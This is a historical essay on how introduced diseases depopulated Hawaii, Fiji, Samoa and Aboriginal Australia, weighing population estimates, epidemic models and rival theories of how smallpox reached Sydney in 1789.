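In many Pacific islands, heavy population loss came before conquest, whereas in Mexico most of the deaths came after it. Hawaii, Tahiti and the Marquesas lost much of their population while islanders still governed themselves, and foreign powers took control decades later. Contact in the Pacific also came late enough for ships' logs and censuses to record parts of the decline.

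### Hawaii's collapse and its independence

James Cook's ships reached Hawaii in January 1778. *The Population of the Hawaiian Islands*, from the OHA Data Book, combines the demographer Robert Schmitt's estimates for the early years with later census counts. Before 1853 the counts did not separate Hawaiians from others, but almost everyone was Hawaiian.

| Year | Hawaiians | Others |
|---|---|---|
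| 1778 | about 300,000 | none |
| 1805 | about 152,000 | very few |
| 1832 | about 124,000 | very few |
| 1853 | 71,019 | 2,119 |
| 1872 | 51,531 | 5,366 |
| 1890 | 40,622 | 49,368 |

By these figures, Hawaii had lost three-quarters of its people by 1853, yet it was still an independent kingdom. Its founder, Kamehameha, had conquered most of the islands in the 1790s, when the population was already falling. The monarchy lasted until 1893, when a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani. The United States annexed the islands five years later.

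Population collapse was therefore not enough to bring about conquest. Disease can make an invading force more effective, but no European power made a sustained attempt to conquer Hawaii during the worst decades. Even a ruler's death from an introduced disease did not have the effect it may have had in Peru. Shanks recounts in *Pacific Island Societies Destabilised by Infectious Diseases* that King Kamehameha II and his queen died in London in 1824, after probably catching measles at a home for soldiers' children. The kingdom lasted almost 70 years after their deaths.

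Disease may still have decided Hawaii's fate in the long run. Bushnell (1993), in *"The Horror" Reconsidered*, calls the population collapse the most important factor in Hawaiians' loss of their land and eventually their independence. Newcomers grew from 3 percent of the population in 1853 to 55 percent in 1890, largely because sugar planters imported workers. If 300,000 Hawaiians had been alive in 1890, the same number of newcomers would have made up only 14 percent. Disease was therefore plausibly decisive in making Hawaiians a minority. Its role in the overthrow of the monarchy is less clear, because a small group carried out the coup while American troops were ashore, and the plantation workers who made up most of the newcomers had little to do with it.

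### How many Hawaiians there were in 1778

Estimates of the Hawaiian Islands' population in 1778 range from 200,000 to a million. The dispute began with James King, one of Cook's lieutenants. He counted houses at Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawaii, and estimated that about 2,400 people lived there, or 800 for each mile of coast. He assumed that three-quarters of the islands' coastline was equally crowded, and arrived at 400,000.

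David Stannard, who also criticized historians for blaming disease alone in the Americas, raised King's figure to at least 800,000. He argued that King had undercounted the people at the bay, ignored inland villages and missed the more crowded windward coasts. Bushnell thinks King's figure was already too high. Kealakekua was one of the largest settlements in the islands, and thousands of people had come there to greet Cook. King tried to allow for these visitors by counting houses instead of people, but Hawaiians could build a small village of huts in two hours. Each family also used at least three houses, including one for sleeping, one where the men ate and one where the women ate. William Bligh, who was on the same voyage, put the total at 242,200.

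Stannard's estimate requires half the population to have died by 1803. Bushnell searched the journals of the many ships that called between 1786 and 1804 and found no report of a major epidemic other than venereal disease. He also points out that Hawaiians were creating new irrigated fields on Oʻahu soon afterwards, which would be surprising if half the island's people had just died.

The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a sudden catastrophe than against a slow decline. A population that halves in 25 years shrinks by 2.7 percent a year, which a captain who stayed for a month could easily miss. Ebenezer Townsend, who visited in 1798, did think the island of Hawaii had fallen from 150,000 people to 100,000 since Cook's time, a decline of about 2 percent a year. But he blamed war, and he took his starting figure from King.

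More recently, Swanson (2019), in *A New Estimate of the Hawaiian Population for 1778*, estimated a population of 683,200 by projecting backwards from the 1910 count of Hawaiians by age. Because the projection covers 132 years, an error of half a percentage point in the annual rate of decline would change the estimate by a factor of almost two, so the true number could be near 350,000.

The choice of estimate for the 1778 population affects the timing of the loss more than its total. About 39,500 Hawaiians were alive in 1896, a loss of 80 percent if the islands had 200,000 people in 1778 and 95 percent if they had 800,000.

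### The diseases that killed most

Hawaii's distance delayed several of the diseases that had devastated the Americas. In a review of Stannard's book, Francis Black (1990), an immunologist who studied isolated Amazonian peoples, calculated that influenza could have lasted at most three rounds of about a week each on a crowded ship, but Cook took 74 weeks to sail from England to Hawaii. Measles did not arrive until 1848 and smallpox until 1853, after regular shipping had begun from California. Tuberculosis and venereal disease could survive the voyage because people carry them for years. They killed slowly, and venereal disease also left many women unable to have children.

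The first sudden epidemic came in 1804, when Kamehameha's army was on Oʻahu preparing to invade Kauaʻi. Hawaiians remembered that victims died within a day. Black suspects typhoid. In *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (2016), Penman, Gupta and Shanks favour dysentery caused by the bacterium *Shigella* and cite estimates of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths. Schmitt's population estimates fall from 266,000 in 1803 to 154,000 in 1804, which implies a far larger toll. The two tolls cannot both be right, so the early part of Schmitt's series is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

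The table compares this epidemic with other first or early outbreaks in the Pacific. The figure for Rotuma, a remote Polynesian island, comes from *Extreme Mortality After First Introduction of Measles Virus* (Shanks, Lee and colleagues, 2011), and most of the others come from Penman and colleagues.

| Epidemic | Disease | Population mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Caroline Islands, 1854 | Smallpox | 40% |
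| Guam, 1856 | Smallpox | about a third |
| Fiji, 1875 | Measles | 20–25% |
| Western Samoa, 1918 | Influenza | about 20% |
| Rotuma, 1911 | Measles | 13% |
| Hawaii, 1804 | Dysentery or typhoid | 2–6%, or 42% by Schmitt's figures |

Shanks (2016), in *Lethality of First Contact Dysentery Epidemics on Pacific Islands*, argues that dysentery probably caused some of the most lethal epidemics in the Pacific, but he warns that the lack of medical observers makes any diagnosis largely speculative. Some writers go further and call dysentery the deadliest disease of the Pacific. On a labour ship that reached Fiji from the Solomon Islands in 1890, half of those who caught it died within ten days.

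Dysentery also followed other diseases. When measles struck Tonga in 1893, the Auckland Star's *Tonga. The Measles Epidemic* attributed most of the roughly 400 deaths on the main island to the dysentery that followed. *Extreme mortality during a historical measles outbreak on Rotuma* (2024) says immune suppression after measles could explain Rotuma's high death toll. Counts of deaths by disease therefore depend partly on whether they attribute deaths to the first infection or the last.

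### Why later epidemics killed fewer people

The worst epidemics did not recur on the same scale. Penman and colleagues found that most island populations with census figures from before 1860 lost 20 to 70 percent of their people in a single event, then slowly recovered. They asked whether natural selection could explain why no comparable crash followed, since the people most likely to die would have left fewer descendants.

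The simulated island had 1,000 people with no immunity. Three diseases arrived at the start and again 15 years later. In a population without immunity, each patient would infect on average 1.5 others with the disease resembling dysentery, 3.5 with the one resembling smallpox or influenza, and 15 with the one resembling measles. A simulation matched the historical pattern if at least 20 percent but less than 70 percent of the people died within a three-month period in the first five years, and no more than 5 percent died in any three-month period between years 15 and 20.

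Without any genetic change, and with constant case fatality rates, the simulations matched only if the dysentery-like disease killed more than 45 percent of its patients and the other two were fairly mild. The reason lies in herd immunity, the protection that a population gains when many of its members are immune. An epidemic cannot grow once the immune share of the population exceeds:

1 − 1/R

R has the same meaning as in the final-size equation. For the dysentery-like disease, where R is 1.5, the threshold is 33 percent, so the survivors of the first outbreak greatly slow the second. For the measles-like disease, the threshold is 93 percent. Measles would soon infect most of the children born since the first outbreak, so the second outbreak could kill few people only if the disease was mild.

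This version of the model is hard to believe, because it requires smallpox to have killed fewer than 15 percent of its patients. The researchers therefore let the case fatality rate fall as more people became immune. They expected this because, once a disease has passed through, most new patients are children instead of the more vulnerable adults, and because fewer people are ill at once, so each patient may receive a smaller dose of the virus. If this effect was strong, the simulations matched even when the smallpox-like disease killed about 30 percent of its first patients.

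Natural selection could also produce the pattern, but in most cases only if protective variants were already common on the islands before the new diseases arrived. Penman and colleagues considered this unlikely but could not rule it out. Their result is another reason to doubt that inherited resistance made much difference.

The model shows that the great crashes could have stopped without selection, but it does not prove that herd immunity stopped them. The best support from outside the model is that case fatality rates fell over successive measles epidemics in Fiji. One weakness is the assumption that survivors stay immune for life, which is true of measles and smallpox but not of dysentery or influenza. The simulated population also grows between epidemics, so the model cannot explain why the Hawaiian population kept shrinking by about 1.5 percent a year from 1805 to 1890.

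### Measles in Fiji, 1875

Fiji's chiefs ceded the islands to Britain in October 1874, so the epidemic that followed cannot explain why Britain acquired them. *Epidemics in Fiji's history* (Halter, Nicole and Subramani, 2023) singles out that epidemic and the 1918 influenza from those that had struck Fiji since the late 1700s.

Late in 1874 the most senior chief, Cakobau, visited Sydney with his sons and caught measles there. They sailed home on the British warship HMS *Dido*, and one of the sons fell ill during the 19-day voyage. Shanks explains that the new colony had no quarantine procedure. When the ship arrived in January 1875, Fijians came aboard to welcome the party and then escorted it ashore.

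Later that month the British called an unprecedented meeting of all 69 high chiefs to explain the cession. The chiefs arrived with hundreds of followers and took the virus home to every part of Fiji. By June, measles had killed between a fifth and a quarter of the population. It had also infected chiefs from the mountains who had recently submitted to the government after eight months of negotiation. The writer of a June 1875 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, did not think the epidemic was helping the colonizers, and warned that these chiefs' deaths would be a "great political evil".

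People's responses to the epidemic probably added to the death toll. The Auckland Star's *Later from Fiji* reported in July that 110 people from one bay had died in the bush after fleeing there to escape the disease, and that the inhabitants of one town deserted and burned it after 130 deaths. Those who fled would have had less food and shelter, and they could still infect one another. Where people stayed, few were well enough to nurse the sick. Black notes that during the first measles epidemic in Brazil's Xingu Park, fewer people died once help arrived.

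Measles killed only about 6 percent of the 140 Fijian police who had accompanied Cakobau, although Shanks says that no Fijian had previously had the disease. He doubts that better medical care saved them, since doctors had no antibiotics. But having someone to bring them regular meals and water could have helped even without effective medicine, and most of the police were presumably healthy young men. Their lower death rate shows that a lack of acquired immunity did not by itself make a 20 percent death rate inevitable.

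Shanks reports that all or nearly all of the 69 chiefs died, but acknowledges that the records are uncertain. Cakobau recovered and lived until 1883. A death rate near 100 percent would be extraordinary for measles under any conditions. If the chiefs did die at a much higher rate than other Fijians, crowding is a plausible reason. Custom required attendants and would-be heirs to stay close to a dying chief, which exposed him to many other infections.

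The deaths left Fiji with few experienced leaders just as British rule began. The population also did not recover, and colonists brought in contract labourers from India to work on the plantations. As in Hawaii, disease changed the makeup of the islands' population more than it affected who ruled them.

### Quarantine and the influenza of 1918

The Fijian epidemic was unplanned, but officials could have prevented it. Measles was easy to recognize, and a passenger had fallen ill before the ship reached port. According to Hansard's *Fiji the epidemic questions*, a minister told the House of Commons in 1876 that the colonial secretary had found "grave neglect" but could not decide how to divide the blame.

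Hawaiians had tried to keep disease out much earlier. Bushnell reports that in 1806 the chief at Honolulu refused to let a ship into the inner harbour because it had a sick man aboard, and that his people explained that an American ship had brought disease before. Across the Pacific, quarantine largely confined smallpox to a few island groups during the nineteenth century. Smallpox was well suited to quarantine because its rash was unmistakable and everyone feared it.

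Samoa provides the clearest comparison. In late 1918 the steamer *Talune* brought influenza to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed. Influenza was not on the list of diseases that required quarantine, and the military governor had received no special instructions. About 8,000 people died, a fifth of the population. The US naval governor of nearby American Samoa kept infected ships away, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths.

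The people of the two territories shared a language, a culture and many relatives, and the same pandemic threatened both in the same months, so the difference is hard to explain by biology or general living conditions. Two territories are a small sample, but the mechanism is simple, since keeping an infection out prevents deaths from it.

Western Samoa was not strictly a virgin-soil epidemic. Influenza had reached the islands several times before, and had killed no more than 5 percent of its patients. New Zealand soldiers there also caught the 1918 strain, but relatively few died. Shanks gives these death rates for Samoans:

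| Group | Share who died |
|---|---|
| Children | 10% |
| Adult women | 22% |
| Adult men | 30% |
| Heads of families | 47% |
| Councillors | 80% |

The pandemic killed unusually many young adults everywhere, but Samoan leaders were generally older. Shanks again suspects that visitors who crowded around dying leaders infected the leaders with bacterial pneumonia.

Islanders protected by quarantine remained vulnerable to influenza. Niue, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands escaped the pandemic of 1918, but decades later they suffered deadly influenza epidemics from strains that were not especially lethal elsewhere. Isolation had prevented deaths in 1918 but left people without the partial immunity that earlier infections can give.

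### Was overwork more important than first exposure?

The historian Gregory Cushman argues that Europeans weakened Pacific islanders by overworking and exploiting them, which allowed diseases such as tuberculosis and dysentery to take hold. In his view, virgin-soil epidemics were not the main cause of deaths from disease in the region. His account is the Pacific version of the general argument that colonial conditions made disease so deadly.

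Conditions on the labour ships and plantations support him. Recruits from the Solomon Islands and elsewhere died in large numbers in the sugar fields of Fiji and Queensland. Dysentery was so serious on Fiji's plantations that the authorities commissioned a special investigation in 1910. Smallpox spread along the northern coast of New Guinea in 1872 and twice more in the 1890s, and Penman and colleagues link these epidemics to the German plantation economy.

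Islands with few colonists are a harder test of Cushman's argument. In 1804 Hawaii had only a handful of foreign residents and no sugar plantations, yet an epidemic that year killed thousands. John Turnbull, an English traveller who visited Tahiti shortly before 1804, described severe depopulation there some 40 years before France annexed the island. In the Marquesas, tuberculosis, typhoid, influenza and smallpox killed about 80 percent of the people between 1791 and 1864, according to *Emerging infectious diseases and the depopulation of French Polynesia* (Martin and Combes, 1996). France ruled the islands for only about the last third of that period.

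But exploitation did not always require colonists. In 1817, a Russian visitor to Hawaii saw fields left untended because commoners had to cut sandalwood, which their chiefs sold to foreign traders. An American had noticed neglected land in 1804 and blamed the chiefs, who followed Kamehameha from place to place with large retinues. Foreign trade and war could therefore have weakened Hawaiians while they still governed themselves, but nobody has shown that this happened on a scale that could explain most of the deaths.

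The high death rates among elites are the strongest evidence against overwork as an explanation, at least for deaths from measles and influenza. If exhaustion and hunger had been the main causes, the poor should have died at the highest rates. But in Western Samoa the councillors died at four times the rate of the general population, and Fiji's chiefs also seem to have fared worse than commoners, although both groups would have been the first to receive food and help.

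Cushman's argument fits the slower diseases better. Most of Hawaii's population decline after 1805 was gradual, and tuberculosis kills more people when they are poor, crowded and badly fed. But venereal disease could have caused much of this decline by preventing births, whether or not anyone was overworked. Cook's crews had introduced it by the end of 1778, more than a century before the kingdom fell.

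## Smallpox in Aboriginal Australia, 1789 and 1829–31

Distance kept smallpox out of Hawaii until 1853, 75 years after Cook's ships arrived. Australia was also months from Europe by sea, yet smallpox broke out at Sydney only 15 months after the British founded a colony there. Historians disagree about how it arrived, and some suspect the colonists released it on purpose.

The First Fleet's 11 ships landed in January 1788 after eight months at sea, carrying roughly 1,500 sailors, convicts and family members. *Large size of the Australian Indigenous population prior to its massive decline* (Williams, Tobler and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arthur Phillip, the first governor, thought about 1,500 Aboriginal people lived within ten miles of Sydney Cove. If he was right, the newcomers were about as numerous as the Aboriginal people living nearby.

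### What the colonists saw

In April 1789 colonists began to find the bodies of Aboriginal people around Sydney Harbour. Newton Fowell, a naval officer quoted by the National Museum of Australia, described people "laying Dead on the Beaches and in the Caverns of Rocks". Most lay between the remains of two small fires, with water within reach. Watkin Tench, a captain of marines, reported pustules like those of smallpox. The colonists escaped the disease because most had been exposed to it in infancy.

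Smithsonian magazine's *Smallpox Scabs That British Doctors Used to Inoculate Patients* quotes the colonial official David Collins's account of an Aboriginal man whom the colonists took to the harbour to look for his companions. They found nobody alive, and he cried out, "All dead! All dead!" The man was almost certainly Arabanoo, whom the colonists had kidnapped on New Year's Eve.

SBS (2022) puts the deaths at more than half of the Aboriginal people in the Sydney Basin, and the museum at up to 70 percent. If Phillip's figure is right, these losses would have left 450 to 750 people near the settlement, and the colonists would suddenly have outnumbered them by two or three to one. But nobody counted the dead, and some of the missing had fled. Shane Ingrey, a researcher from the Dharawal people of the Sydney area, points to First Fleet observations of his people fishing in the harbour again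 within about a month (James Cook University, *Modelling reveals Sydney’s 1789 smallpox outbreak killed as many as 220,000*).

A loss of 70 percent would also mean that smallpox killed at least 70 percent of the people it infected, more than twice the usual rate. Fowell's description suggests one possible reason. Relatives seem to have left the sick with fire and water and then run away, so no one was there to nurse them once the water ran out.

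Smallpox returned four decades later. Settlers saw it in 1829–30, and *Invisible Invaders* (Campbell 2002) traces it through south-eastern Australia from 1828 to 1832. The records don't date the outbreak precisely, and Williams and colleagues place it between 1826 and 1838. Survivors of the first epidemic were immune, but they were all about 40 or older by then, so most people in the south-east had no more acquired immunity than people had had in 1789. In some of the later outbreaks, colonists gave food to the sick, and surgeons vaccinated Aboriginal people in some districts. Campbell writes that the population still fell catastrophically.

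### A sick passenger or a bottle of scabs

A sick passenger on the First Fleet is an unlikely source of the 1789 outbreak. Successive cases of smallpox are two or three weeks apart, so the virus could have survived the voyage only if at least 12 people had caught it one after another. The records contain no case on any ship, and most adults aboard were immune. The outbreak also began 15 months after the fleet arrived.

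The epidemic could also have come from the colonists' medical supplies. Before vaccination, doctors protected people from smallpox by variolation, rubbing powdered scabs from a patient into scratches on the skin. This usually caused a mild case followed by immunity. Tench wrote that the Fleet's surgeons had brought variolous matter in bottles, though he thought it absurd to blame the epidemic on it. The economic historian Noel Butlin took the possibility seriously in the 1980s, and Chris Warren has defended it since.

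This explanation works only if the virus could have survived in the scabs. By April 1789, scabs from England would have been nearly two years old and been through two Sydney summers. Alan Williams, an archaeologist who has worked on the question, suggests in Live Science's *British vial of smallpox scabs triggered the devastating 1789 outbreak* that the surgeons may have restocked in Rio de Janeiro or Cape Town. No surviving record confirms this, and even scabs from Cape Town would have been well over a year old.

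French ships also visited Botany Bay in early 1788, but they left more than a year before the outbreak, so a sick French sailor is as hard to connect to it as a sick British passenger.

### The northern route

Campbell argues that smallpox arrived through northern Australia. Fishermen from Makassar, in what is now Indonesia, had been sailing there since the mid-eighteenth century to collect trepang, or sea cucumber. Some stayed up to six months. Smallpox was common in their home islands, and in the 1870s newcomers to the Northern Territory saw pockmarked Aboriginal people. Campbell concludes that the fishermen introduced the disease four or five times between the 1780s and the 1860s.

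The crossing was short enough for smallpox to reach Australia. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia that defends the northern theory, about 2,000 fishermen came each year and the voyage took 10 to 15 days. A man who caught smallpox just before leaving could therefore have fallen ill after he landed.

The difficulty with a northern origin is that smallpox would have had to travel about 2,000 miles overland to reach Sydney. At the pace it spread in Mexico in 1520, about 150 miles in four months, this would have taken roughly four and a half years. The fishermen had been coming for long enough to allow for this, so timing alone does not rule out the north. But the disease would have had to pass through a chain of at least 75 people, many of them in dry country with few inhabitants. If it had to pass through 75 communities, with a 95 percent chance of spreading from each one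 to the next, it would reach Sydney only 2 percent of the time, or 47 percent of the time if the chance at each step were 99 percent.

Campbell's explanation also requires an unlikely coincidence. If a northern epidemic reached Sydney once in the 40 years before 1790, and was equally likely to do so at any time, the chance that it arrived in the colony's first 15 months is about 3 percent. The historian Henry Reynolds, who in 2020 still called the cause of the epidemic "a real mystery", told Live Science that such timing "was always improbable".

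Campbell can reply that the epidemic covered much of eastern Australia and that Europeans were present to describe it only at Sydney. This would explain why the first report came from Sydney, but not why the disease reached Sydney so soon after the British did. She also can't date the Sydney epidemic much earlier. An earlier epidemic should have left scars, but by her own account, the naturalist Joseph Banks saw few skin marks on Aboriginal people in 1770, and a naval surgeon thought the people of Sydney Cove very healthy in 1788.

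In his foreword to Campbell's book, the virologist Frank Fenner notes that smallpox from European ships stayed within Australia's port cities between 1857 and 1903, whereas the Aboriginal outbreaks travelled slowly over great distances. This contrast is less useful for deciding whether smallpox arrived by sea or by land in 1789, because vaccination had made the later townspeople much harder to infect. The people around Sydney in 1789 had no immunity, so the disease could have spread far from them whichever way it arrived.

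Her theory has the advantage of giving both outbreaks the same kind of source, whereas a bottle of scabs from 1787 cannot explain smallpox in 1829. Fenner also reports little disagreement that the outbreaks of the 1860s began with sailors from the islands to the north, and Campbell describes those outbreaks in both eastern and western Australia. By then, however, colonists and their livestock had opened new routes across the country, so a journey possible in the 1860s may not have been possible in the 1780s.

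### The case for chickenpox

The historians' dispute about the route assumes that the disease was smallpox. Boyd Hunter and John Carmody have argued that it was chickenpox. This would explain how the disease could have reached Sydney without an outbreak at sea. The chickenpox virus stays in the body for life and can reappear decades later as shingles, which can infect other people, so a healthy-looking adult could have brought it.

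Both diseases were common childhood infections in Britain, so the colonists' escape doesn't help to decide between them. The death toll, however, makes smallpox much more likely. Chickenpox is more dangerous in adults than in children, but it rarely kills even adults, and to halve the population it would have had to kill at least half of the people who caught it. Hunger and neglect would have had to make it many times deadlier than usual. The colonists also knew smallpox and its scars from personal experience. A letter in Australian Book Review says that Warren has rebutted the chickenpox theory and complains that Carmody's supporting sources were his own publications, though that complaint doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

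### A simulation of the epidemic

In July 2026 Matthew Nitschke, a disease modeller at Flinders University, and 14 co-authors published a test of the two routes in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Five of them describe it for general readers in Bradshaw, Russell and colleagues (2026), *Sydney’s 1789 smallpox epidemic came from the First Fleet*. The team divided Australia into patches, each with its own population, and simulated smallpox spreading between them along the paths people used for water, food, trade, ceremony and family visits. Each infection depended partly on chance, so the outcome differed from run to run. The team also varied how many people each patient infected.

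In the simulations, an epidemic that started in the north was extremely unlikely to reach Sydney in time, even when the researchers assumed generous rates of movement and ideal contact between groups. One that started at Sydney spread along the coasts and up rivers such as the Murray and the Lachlan. It could have gone as far north as Townsville and as far west as Adelaide, and lasted up to 21 years, but large parts of the continent escaped.

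If the epidemic lasted 21 years, it ended by 1810, and smallpox must have entered Australia again before the 1829 outbreak, perhaps from the north. The study is therefore consistent with Campbell being right about the second outbreak and wrong about the first.

The estimated toll is 40,000 to 220,000 deaths, though some news reports gave only the higher number. For both figures, the researchers assumed that smallpox killed 60 percent of those who caught it, a rate they took from outbreaks elsewhere among people with little or no immunity. At that rate, 220,000 deaths mean about 367,000 infections. If smallpox spread in the same way but killed the usual 30 percent, the upper figure would be 110,000. The toll also depends on how many people lived in Australia, and the researchers used recent population estimates that are much higher than older ones.

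### Can a model of spread identify the source?

The comparison gave the Sydney explanation a slight advantage. A simulation that starts with an infected person at Sydney will naturally produce an outbreak there, whereas in one that starts in the north, the disease has to spread the whole distance first. Starting at Sydney also assumes the hardest step in that explanation, that the virus survived in a bottle and escaped.

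The difference can be put as a formula. Let a be the chance that live virus escaped from the colony's supplies by April 1789, and let b be the chance that smallpox from the north reached Sydney in the same 15 months. If these are the only two possible sources and both chances are small, the probability that the colony was the source is:

a / (a + b)

If a is 5 percent and b is 0.1 percent, this is 98 percent. If a is also 0.1 percent, it is only 50 percent. The simulations are evidence that b is very small, but they can't give a value for a, which depends on how long dried scabs stay infectious in warm weather and on what the surgeons had with them. Smithsonian magazine quotes the researchers as writing only that at least one surgeon "likely" carried variolous matter or acquired it on the way, but Tench's statement makes this more certain than "likely" suggests.

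The estimate of b depends in turn on how Aboriginal people travelled in the 1780s, which no one recorded at the time. *A spatio-stochastic SEIR model of the 1789 smallpox epidemic in Dharawal Country* (Nitschke, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed model of the south-east that allows for seasonal travel and for people avoiding infected places. It draws on later descriptions of language groups and homelands and on often vague reports of smallpox, and acknowledges that such fragmentary accounts limit the model's precision. An obvious further test would be to simulate the outbreaks of the 1860s. If a model that allowed for the new routes still could not reproduce the spread of smallpox south from the northern coast, its result for 1789 would be less convincing.

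The colony is now clearly the more likely source, though Ann McGrath, a historian who was not involved in the study, went slightly too far when she told Live Science that it "convincingly refutes" the northern theory. The Sydney theory requires only that a bottle of scabs stayed infectious longer than one might expect, which is more plausible than the long chain of infections and the coincidence of timing that the northern theory requires.

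### Accident, theft or intent

Even if the virus came from a surgeon's bottle, someone could have handled the scabs carelessly, an Aboriginal person could have taken the bottle without knowing what was in it, or a colonist could have infected people deliberately. Each would have led to the same epidemic, so modelling its spread can't show which one happened. Nitschke's team agrees that its work provides no direct evidence of intent.

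Warren argues for deliberate release. Doyle and Saunders agree in *How the kidnapping of a First Nations man on New Year’s Eve*, and suggest that the epidemic began when the colonists seized Arabanoo at Manly. The colonists handed out gifts there, and people fell ill some weeks later. The timing is a problem for this version. If a gift had infected someone on 31 December and each patient had infected five others, the fourth round of transmission would have produced 625 new cases by late March at the latest, in a population of perhaps 1,500. The colonists should have found bodies before April. Transmission probably began only about a month before the outbreak, according to Dagens' *Disease model challenges origin theory for Australia's 1789 smallpox outbreak*, a news report on the July study. If the man at the harbour was Arabanoo, he was still well enough in April to search for his friends.

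Williams told Live Science that the release may have been an accident because people at the time did not understand what caused disease. This argument is weak because the surgeons, though they knew nothing about viruses, knew from variolation that scabs could give someone smallpox. A British attempt to infect besiegers at Fort Pitt in North America in 1763 also suggests that some officers would have been willing to spread the disease deliberately.

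Deliberate release remains possible, but there is no positive evidence that anyone at Sydney did it. The researchers found no account of a plan, though a guilty man would hardly have written one down. They think Phillip is an unlikely culprit because he was trying to build good relations with Aboriginal people, but the marines and convicts under him may not have shared that aim. David Ingrey, a senior Dharawal elder, says that many families suspect deliberate release but that "this still needs to be looked at".

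### How many people lived in Australia in 1788

Estimates of the Aboriginal population in 1788 differ almost as widely as those for the Americas in 1492. In 1930 the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown proposed 250,000 to 300,000 people, but warned that this was almost certainly too low because his informants had seen communities that colonization had already disrupted. L. R. Smith's minimum, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics cites, was 315,000. Butlin was the first to systematically account for epidemics, and by 1986 his estimate had reached 1.1 million.

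A study by Williams and 14 co-authors, published in September 2026, doubles that figure. Its median is 2.22 million, with a likely range of about 1 to 4 million. The researchers avoided colonial head counts and combined three kinds of evidence, which they explain in an article that the Hindustan Times carried. Each kind has a serious weakness, which their 2024 preprint makes easier to see:

- **Radiocarbon dates.** More than 5,000 dates from archaeological sites give a rate of population growth, which Williams applied to 1,000 or 2,000 founders over 50,000 years. This gave about 1.2 million people. Over so long a period, an average growth rate that is one-tenth too low roughly halves the result.
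- **DNA.** One study of DNA inherited through mothers implies an effective population size of 308,000 to 2.4 million. Another implies anything from about 23,000 to 5.9 million. As with the Taíno, nobody has measured the multiplier needed to turn these figures into a head count.
- **Food supply.** Plant growth suggests that the land could have supported 5.2 million people who lived without farming. This is how many people could have lived there, which may be more than actually did.

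For the preprint, the researchers drew 10,000 random values from the range of each estimate, pooled them and took the median, which was then 2.51 million. Leaving out the most uncertain DNA estimate lowered it to 2.34 million. The median depends on which estimates are pooled, and one very high estimate pulls it up. The study is good evidence that Radcliffe-Brown's figure was far too low, but it does not rule out a population close to Butlin's.

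Smith's estimate of 177,000 to 193,000 Indigenous people in 1861 is the best figure for the mid-nineteenth century. The table uses the midpoint, 185,000, to show the change implied by each starting population.

| People in 1788 | Loss by 1861 | Average decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 315,000 | 41% | 0.7% |
| 750,000 | 75% | 1.9% |
| 1.1 million | 83% | 2.4% |
| 2.22 million | 92% | 3.3% |
| 4 million | 95% | 4.1% |

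Williams's team puts the loss at 93 percent, as SciTechDaily reports, and estimates 2.06 million excess deaths (those beyond what a stable population would have suffered), or about 28,200 a year for 73 years. In the preprint, the researchers started a simulated population at the 1788 estimate and raised annual deaths until it matched the figure for 1861. The result is therefore close to the difference between the two populations, which is 2.22 million minus 185,000, or 2.04 million. The team's range for excess deaths runs from 700,000 to 4.2 million, mainly because the starting population is so uncertain.

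The method also counts any shortfall in births as deaths. The simulation kept fertility near its normal level, but venereal disease, hunger and the abduction of women could all have lowered the real birth rate.

The 1861 date raises a further difficulty, because few or no colonists then lived in much of northern and western Australia. The food-supply model puts some of the densest population in the northern savannah, so a loss of more than 90 percent across the continent would mean that epidemics had emptied regions well before colonists settled them. The July study found that the 1789 epidemic did not reach most of the north and west. Either later epidemics did, or the 1861 figure leaves out many people beyond the frontier, or the estimate of 2.22 million is too high. According to the preprint, Smith's figure for 1861 is probably too low.

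### Disease, killing and dispossession

Williams's team writes that its model cannot reliably divide the deaths in these totals among disease, frontier killing and what it calls structural violence, which includes forced labour, hunger and removal from the land.

Frontier killing left better evidence than most other causes of death. A database of colonial massacres lists hundreds of incidents, but it includes only those that meet strict standards of proof, so the true number must be higher. After the colonial government successfully prosecuted some of the men who murdered Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in 1838, killers and witnesses increasingly left the number of dead out of their accounts. Recent studies, some using the records of Queensland's Native Police, estimate that at least tens of thousands of people were killed, and possibly more than 100,000.

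Even 100,000 killings would be about 5 percent of 2.06 million deaths. If the starting population was 750,000, they would be about 18 percent of the loss. A higher estimate of the 1788 population therefore increases the total loss but reduces the share due to direct killing. These shares are, if anything, too high, because some of the killings took place after 1861.

If the 1789 epidemic killed 220,000 people, it accounts for about 11 percent of the estimated deaths and was not the main cause. The rest would have to come from later smallpox, measles, influenza, tuberculosis, hunger and low birth rates. Colonization made several of these worse, as it did in the Americas.

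In Victoria, in the south-east, the effects of smallpox and settlement can be roughly separated by date, because permanent British settlement began there only in 1835. By one set of estimates, smallpox had by then halved the Aboriginal population twice, from about 60,000 to 15,000. Within a decade of settlement, government sources counted only 2,000 people, a loss of 87 percent. The two larger figures are guesses based on an assumed death rate from smallpox, and the count of 2,000 probably missed people. If the figures are approximately right, smallpox killed most of the original population before the settlers arrived, and the survivors then died or disappeared at a rate that smallpox does not explain.

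The Aboriginal population kept falling after smallpox had gone, partly because of tuberculosis. The last large smallpox outbreak among Aboriginal people ended around 1870, but Smith estimates that their population across Australia fell from about 185,000 in 1861 to about 80,000 in 1930.

Campbell argues that Aboriginal people could not resist the settlers during the epidemics and soon lost their land. This is plausible for Sydney, where the colony was weak and the epidemic removed half or more of its neighbours, and for Victoria, where sheep farmers arrived a few years after the second outbreak. The case that smallpox determined who would control the continent is weaker. Frontier fighting went on for more than a century, much of it in regions the 1789 epidemic never reached, and Britain could keep sending people. In the 2024 preprint's reconstruction, colonists did not outnumber Indigenous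 Australians until about 1847, almost 60 years after the first outbreak.

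## Claims of deliberate infection, from Fort Pitt onward

In 1763 the garrison of Fort Pitt, a British post on the site of present-day Pittsburgh, tried to give smallpox to the people besieging it. Wheelis, in *Biological warfare before 1914*, considers this the only convincingly documented case of deliberate infection before the First World War. Historians still disagree about whether the attempt worked and how many others there were. Nobody has found positive evidence that anyone released smallpox on purpose at Sydney in 1789.

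### The gift at Fort Pitt

In the spring of 1763 a confederation of peoples inspired by the Ottawa leader Pontiac attacked British posts around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio Valley. Britain had promised to withdraw from the region after its war with France but had stayed. Eight forts fell. At Fort Pitt about 330 men and more than 200 women and children crowded inside the walls. On 16 June the commander, Captain Simeon Ecuyer, reported that smallpox had broken out and that he had built a hospital.

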